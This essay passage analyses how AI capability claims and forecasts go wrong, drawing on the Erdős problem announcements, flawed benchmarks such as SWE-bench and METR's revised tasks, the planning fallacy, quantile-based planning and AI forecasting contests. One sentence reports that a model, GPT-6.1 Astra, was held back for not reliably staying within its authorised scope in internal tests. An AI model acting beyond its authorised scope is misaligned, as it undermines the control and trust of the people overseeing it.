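*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that researchers who try to avoid hype often understate what AI systems can do. In 2017 two researchers showed that adding text to the passages in a reading benchmark could fool the software but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the hardest altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems, so a reader who relied on them would have underestimated the newer model's score by about 30 points.

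Even careful critics are often out of date. Bowman sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Good analysis takes time, and researchers often choose older models to reproduce earlier results. If time horizons double every seven months, a three-year-old model has about one thirty-fifth of the horizon of a current one.

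Some dismissals make no prediction at all. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it, but a system without meaning in that sense might still translate perfectly well. (Marcus's wall was hard to test for a simpler reason, since he gave no date for it.)

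Test designers can also guarantee that a model fails by keeping only the questions it gets wrong. That model will score zero, and similar models will do badly, whatever their general ability.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick the model. He does not propose the same rule for successes, because developers try to keep successes in the next generation of models and remove failures. A forecaster can therefore usually assume that an ability will last, but needs a specific reason to assume that a weakness will, although unreliability has lasted.

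### Ten problems that were already solved

Both kinds of error appeared within a few days in October 2025. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website as open or solved. Mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

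Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the post embarrassing. It soon came down, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

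A reader should then have gone back to what they believed about AI and open problems before the post, perhaps with a higher opinion of GPT-5 as a search tool. Some commentators went further. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was good evidence of how carefully OpenAI's executives checked their posts, but that had little bearing on what the company's next model would do.

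Some Erdős problems listed as "open" already had published answers, and it was reasonable to expect that more would turn up. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which includes a corrected account by Sellke and a co-author, notes that mathematicians had already wasted effort on such problems. On Christmas Day, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

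Ten days later the same pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and a second AI system checked the logic. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of AI solving an Erdős problem autonomously, though an earlier solution could still turn up. Readers now had good evidence that AI could solve some neglected problems, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a database of attempts in which only 1% to 2% succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. Bloom's site had listed 685 open problems at the end of October, so trying each one once at that rate would give roughly 7 to 14 solutions, and the reasonable forecast was occasional minor results.

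Anyone who had taken the October correction as proof of a lasting limit was wrong by May. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation".

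Bloom changed his mind too. He had criticised people for using his list to measure AI, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. But in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he and Adamczewski call the unit distance result and two others a watershed.

### What the headline numbers counted

People who followed AI through headline numbers would have struggled to tell how fast it was improving, because each number measured something different.

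| Date | Headline number | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 solves 10 Erdős problems | No new solutions, 10 found in published papers |
| January 2026 | Google DeepMind addresses 13 of 700 | 4 or 5 new solutions |
| February 2026 | AI helps to solve about 100 | At least 2 original proofs |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind solves 9 of 353 | 4 problems clearly solved |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on many topics | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems tried |

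For the January study, Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. The paper warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include answers found in the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. The February row comes from Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026), whose text supports far fewer original proofs than its headline suggests.

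The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* reported nine solutions from May. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these were nine formal statements covering seven problems. Two of those problems remain open, and whether a third is solved depends on how one reads the question. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's manuscripts were unverified when the company released them.

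OpenAI reported how many problems it tried, which is unusual. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", so the success rate is unknown. Tao also says that companies often omit the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to avoid most of these faults. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems that were still open. Five AI models each had one attempt at proving or disproving each problem in Lean, with at most $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

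With only two successes, the true success rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. The test may also understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. And $300 is tiny compared with the cost of the thousands of agents that OpenAI ran on Navier–Stokes. Still, a forecaster can use this result more easily than most announcements, because it gives a success rate at a known price.

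### Broken tests and changed tests

Benchmark questions and marking can also be faulty. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench in which models were given only a bug report and had to name the file containing the bug. The models succeeded far more often on projects in the benchmark than on other projects, which suggests that they had memorised part of the answers.

Benchmark scores can also be too low because some tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had this fault, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved only the others would score around 84%. To score higher, a model would have to pass some of the faulty tests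 through luck or memory. Nobody knows whether faulty tests lower scores by about as much as memorised answers raise them.

A revised test can make progress look faster even if the models stay the same. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's original and revised tasks. Each doubling on the original tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised ones. A doubling time of seven months on the original tasks would therefore become 5.8 months on the revised ones. With only seven models, the true figure could be from about 5.0 to 6.9 months. Someone who combined original and revised results on one chart could mistake the change of tasks for faster progress.

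Results also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models, while the higher one is better for predicting what a well-equipped user can achieve.

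Even the wording of a request can affect how capable a model appears. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem when he and Price told it that nobody knew the answer, so they misled it into treating the problems as easier. A researcher who described the problems honestly would have concluded that the model was less capable.

### Fifty-two results from one source

Independent measurements would expose many of these faults, but few exist. Costa collected public records on 62 AI models up to August 2026. Excluding release details, the records contained 71 numerical results, of which 52 (73%) came from METR. The collection is about as varied as one drawn equally from two sources (one divided by the sum of the sources' squared shares, 0.54, is 1.85). If METR's tasks favour certain models, all 52 results may share the error.

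The audit is a preprint by a single author, Costa, who chose the models partly to compare METR's horizons with the computing power used in training. A broader collection would probably include a smaller share of results from METR. The audit also classes 76% of the results as "laboratory releases", but this is not the share that companies reported about their own models. Only 17 of the 71 results fall outside that class, so it must include at least 35 of METR's.

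Evidence is even scarcer on how much extra compute improves capability. Only seven models had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Some evidence is not public, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's November report.

### A dispute over one word

An accurate summary can still lead readers to the wrong prediction. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts with a standard that superforecasters set in 2024. In February 2026 the institute wrote that superforecasters were "most bullish" about automated forecasting. Their median date for AI to beat that standard was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

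Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the summary left out the superforecasters' reasons. In the full report, many of them thought AI would win early because of how the benchmark works. Its questions often concern weather, sport or financial data, where AI has an advantage, and the human standard is fixed. AI systems also get many attempts. If luck alone gave an AI a 2% chance of passing each fortnightly round, and the rounds were independent, it would have a 41% chance of passing at least once in a year.

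The summary mentioned that people disagree about what the milestone would mean, so it was incomplete rather than false. The 2028 date is a useful forecast of the benchmark result but a poor forecast of when AI will match superforecasters on geopolitical questions with little data, which is what many readers would have taken "bullish" to mean.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, reported that they were "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on one class of questions, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59. If these are error scores, the superforecasters' error was about a third smaller than the AI's, and Good Judgment chose the more flattering comparison, which is that the AI's error was almost 50% larger.

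### Who gains from a misleading claim?

It is well documented that companies test and announce their own models. Margondai and colleagues note that most of the strongest claims of AI beating experts come from the systems' makers, and that an exception is the gold medal at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, which was officially certified. It is much harder to show that companies exaggerate to attract money. Lipton writes that, in his experience, press coverage of a start-up's research sometimes attracts investors, but he and Steinhardt call their whole account of causes speculation. OpenAI has also published its agents' high failure rates on research tasks, which it would be unlikely to do if company publications were only advertising.

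Academics have incentives too. Early in Lipton's doctorate, a senior colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. Bowman suspects that some researchers stress the limits of AI in the hope of discouraging harmful uses. He offers no evidence of how often this happens, but he gives a good reason not to do it. A company that can see its system working will stop believing those researchers, even when they are right about the harm.

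Some news headlines have been documented to differ from the articles below them. The reason may be a wish for clicks, or the difficulty of fitting a result such as "at least two original proofs and many old ones" into a headline.

A motive is weak evidence that a claim is false. Hassabis runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he was right about Weil's post. OpenAI had as much to gain from announcing the unit distance result in May 2026 as from announcing the ten solutions in October 2025. The May announcement held up because it came with a proof that outside mathematicians had already read.

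## How can plans allow for forecasts that miss?

Even honest forecasters with good data miss, and companies, governments and researchers have to plan anyway. Psychologists have studied how plans go wrong since the 1970s. The error they know best is underestimating how long work will take. Forecasters made the opposite error on AI benchmarks, expecting progress to take longer than it did.

### Why projects run late

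People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that their earlier ones ran late. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. They blamed an "internal approach", in which planners think through the steps of the current project and neglect how long similar projects took. Each possible setback looks unlikely, so planners leave it out. But a project with eight possible setbacks, each with an independent 10% chance of happening, has a 43% chance of avoiding them all.

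Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing their theses. They asked each student for a best estimate of the finishing date, and for the dates if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could.

| Assumption behind the prediction | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
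| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, not counting four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Roughly half the students took longer than their worst-case estimates. Their predictions were still informative, since those who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). A supervisor who multiplied every best estimate by 1.6 would have been about right on average.

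In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with their prediction, and the optimism disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky had similarly recommended that planners ask how long such projects usually last, not only what might go wrong with their own.

### Why benchmark forecasts miss in the other direction

Buehler and colleagues also asked people to predict when somebody else would finish a task. These observers made more use of past experience, and the finish times they predicted were too late. Forecasters outside the AI companies are also observers, and they underestimated how well other people's models would score, which means they expected a given score to take longer to reach than it did. The comparison is loose, since the observers in the experiment judged one student at a time and not an industry.

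A project finishes on time only if nothing important goes wrong, but a benchmark record rises if any one developer succeeds. Suppose eight companies each have a 20% chance of a large advance in a given year. Any one company that promises an advance will probably disappoint, yet if their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. The true figure would be lower because the companies share methods and suppliers, but still well above 20%. Products can therefore arrive late in the same year that records are broken early. ChatGPT's launch also fits this pattern, because the size of its audience depended on the choices of millions of people and not on OpenAI's schedule.

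Delayed releases offer a partial test of whether setbacks at individual companies stop the industry's record from rising. In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The record still rose in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points more than GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

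This is weak evidence. Planners leave out setbacks like a failed safety test, but holding back a finished model is different from taking too long to build one. Journalists also have more reason to report a cancelled release than one that happens on time, so two cases can't show how often releases are late.

### Plans that fell short

Anthropic planned for too little demand. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter.

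An annualised rate makes the miss sound bigger than it was at the time. Growing eightyfold in a year means tripling every quarter, while growing tenfold means multiplying by 1.8 every quarter. By the end of March, demand would have been about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. It would have reached eight times the plan only if that pace had lasted all year, which it did not. Annualised revenue was about $65 billion in September, roughly 30% above what tenfold growth would have produced by then, although a shortage of computing power may have held revenue down.

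Tenfold growth was hardly a timid plan, either. It matched Anthropic's own revenue trend, and Epoch AI had called extending that trend aggressive.

The people who test AI models also ran out of tests that were hard enough. METR warned that its tasks were unreliable above 16 hours and announced much longer ones about six months later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in between. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest section, the best model scored about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared the section saturated 14 months later. Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the think tank RAND, had recommended FrontierMath as an example of a test that should resist saturation far longer than most.

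Evaluators have to build tests for models that don't exist yet, so if they misjudge the pace of progress, they may make the tasks too short or too long. Suppose a set of tasks takes a year to build and should stay useful for another year. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the longest tasks must be about 11 times as long as today's horizon. If it doubles every four months, they must be 64 times as long. With a horizon of 16 hours today, the longest tasks would take a person a month of work in the first case and half a year in the second. Few evaluators could afford to time enough people on half-year tasks.

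### A rule for unequal costs

The median forecast is the right target for a plan only if preparing too little costs as much as preparing too much. Call the cost of each missing unit u and the cost of each surplus unit o. The planner should then prepare for this quantile of the forecast:

u / (u + o)

A planner can decide how much to buy by considering one more unit at a time, such as a rack of chips. Let p be the probability that demand turns out to be lower than the plan. The extra rack is wasted with probability p, which costs o, and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − p, which saves u. Buying more is worthwhile until the expected saving, u(1 − p), equals the expected cost, op, which happens when p = u/(u + o). If being one rack short costs four times as much as having one too many, the planner should prepare for the 80th percentile of forecast demand.

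Planning for a high percentile of a forecast instead of its median changes the plan more when the forecast is wide. Suppose a company's median forecast is tenfold growth, and the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the 90% interval runs from 3.3-fold to 30-fold, the 80th percentile is about 18-fold. If the interval runs from no growth to 100-fold, the 80th percentile is about 32-fold. Even with the wider interval, the company would plan for a full year of eightyfold growth only if a shortage cost more than 13 times as much as a surplus.

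### Where the rule breaks down

Planners can't use the rule well if their percentiles are wrong. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a planner who prepared for the superforecasters' 80th percentile would have been surprised by the results on MATH and MMLU and only just prepared for the result on QuALITY. Such a plan gives a false sense of safety because it appears to include a margin.

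The rule is hard to apply to catastrophes. If being unprepared does 999 times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution, the planner should use the 99.9th percentile, which nobody can estimate for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such unequal harms can be used to justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. It adds that the harms of acting too early are easy to overlook. Premature regulation may favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. A planner who leaves out those harms will set o too low and choose too high a percentile.

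The formula also assumes that the cost per missing or surplus unit stays the same however large the shortage or surplus is. A company that borrows to buy chips may survive a small surplus but go bankrupt with a large one, so its sensible plan may be well below the quantile the formula gives.

Plans can change the outcome, too. The RAND report gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In the same way, an AI company that buys more computing power can serve more customers, so its sales partly depend on its own forecast.

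Some preparations avoid much of the difficulty because they are useful no matter when advanced AI arrives. The RAND report's examples include government staff who can evaluate AI systems and organisations that track what models can do. If little of the money spent on them is wasted when progress is slow, o is small and preparing for a high percentile is cheap.

### Intervals from past errors

Asking people for wider intervals may not help much, since students who imagined the worst case still finished late about half the time. Kahneman and Tversky suggest looking at how wrong similar forecasts have been. They note that very different projects are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by the percentage each went over budget.

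The same method can be applied to benchmark forecasts if errors are measured in log-odds, which makes a miss near 90% comparable with one near 50%. Eight of the one-year forecasts discussed earlier can be used: those for MATH and MMLU made in 2021 and 2022, and the AI Digest medians for FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld. Subtracting each forecast from its outcome gives errors from −0.55 (SWE-bench Verified) to 1.94 (MATH in 2022), with a median of 0.39.

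Someone whose best guess for a new benchmark is 50% could add the lowest and highest of those eight errors to it and get a range from 37% to 87%. If the next error comes from the same distribution as those eight, the result has a 7 in 9 chance, or about 78%, of falling in that range. Several of the errors share causes, so the true chance could be quite different.

A backtest gives only mild support for also correcting the best guess by adding the median error. The four forecasts from 2021 and 2022 also have a median error of 0.39. Adding that to the four AI Digest forecasts would have reduced their average miss from 10.1 points to 8.6, but it would have improved only two of them and made the other two worse. The range of the four earlier errors was more useful, because it contained three of the four later ones. A planner who needs the 80th percentile therefore learns more from the spread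 of past errors than from their median.

### Acting on measured triggers

Planners who can act in stages don't have to commit to everything now. They can agree on a trigger, a measured result that will make them act or at least reconsider. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two triggers that should make planners doubt that advanced AI is far off: AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

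Different policies need different triggers. The RAND report argues that security measures should respond to what a model can do before its release, because a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before expanding help for workers, but they have to set up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance beforehand because that takes years.

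A trigger must also leave time to act. If a safeguard takes a year to put in place and must be ready when AI can do 40-hour tasks, work on it has to start when the time horizon is five hours, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. With a doubling every seven months, work could start at about 12 hours.

Measurement error makes this harder. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could be sure whether the model had crossed a 40-hour threshold. GPT-5 would have set off a three-hour trigger only because METR revised its tasks. One answer is to again weigh the harm of missing a real crossing (u) against the harm of a false alarm (o), and act once the chance that a model has crossed the threshold exceeds o/(u + o). If missing a real crossing is four times as bad as a false alarm, planners should act once that chance exceeds 20%.

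The RAND report advises against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, and people argue about what a milestone means when it arrives. The report suggests using such indicators for regular reassessment instead. That is sensible for laws, but with discretion, people who never wanted to act can easily decide that a result doesn't count. Automatic triggers make most sense where a false alarm does little harm. For example, an evaluator could commission a harder test whenever the best score on the current one passes 30%.

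### AI systems as forecasters

Planners can also use AI to make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

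Speed is the main advantage of forecasting with language models. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model does in half an hour what would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Developers can also test a system on past events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that they give the system only the information available before an event, check its prediction and adjust their instructions. This works only if the language model didn't already learn the outcome in training.

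On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that each Cup has only about fifty questions and that luck matters a lot.

Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals (zero would be a tie), as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

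| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The result also depends on which bots are on the team, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

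The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July using ForecastBench, although the benchmark's human baseline still dates from 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment suspects that some systems mostly copy prices from prediction markets. That would be a serious fault, because when a planner asks about a company's own project, there is no market price to copy.

Planners usually want to know what will happen if they choose one course over another. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested AI on these conditional questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies that order more chips may well earn more the following year, but partly because they order chips when they already expect high demand. To separate cause from correlation, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv,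 a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

AI forecasters have not shown that they can predict AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.90.

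The likely reason is that forecasters rely on past experience, which leads them to expect AI's older, slower pace to return. Yet Kahneman and Tversky recommended this same reliance on experience to correct the planning fallacy. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't solve the problem with AI forecasts. The institute's experts told the blog that the forecaster simply raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what the assumption implies.

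AI forecasters are a better choice for the parts of a plan that depend on ordinary events. One question in the summer Metaculus Cup was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centre development, which any company planning its computing capacity would want to know.
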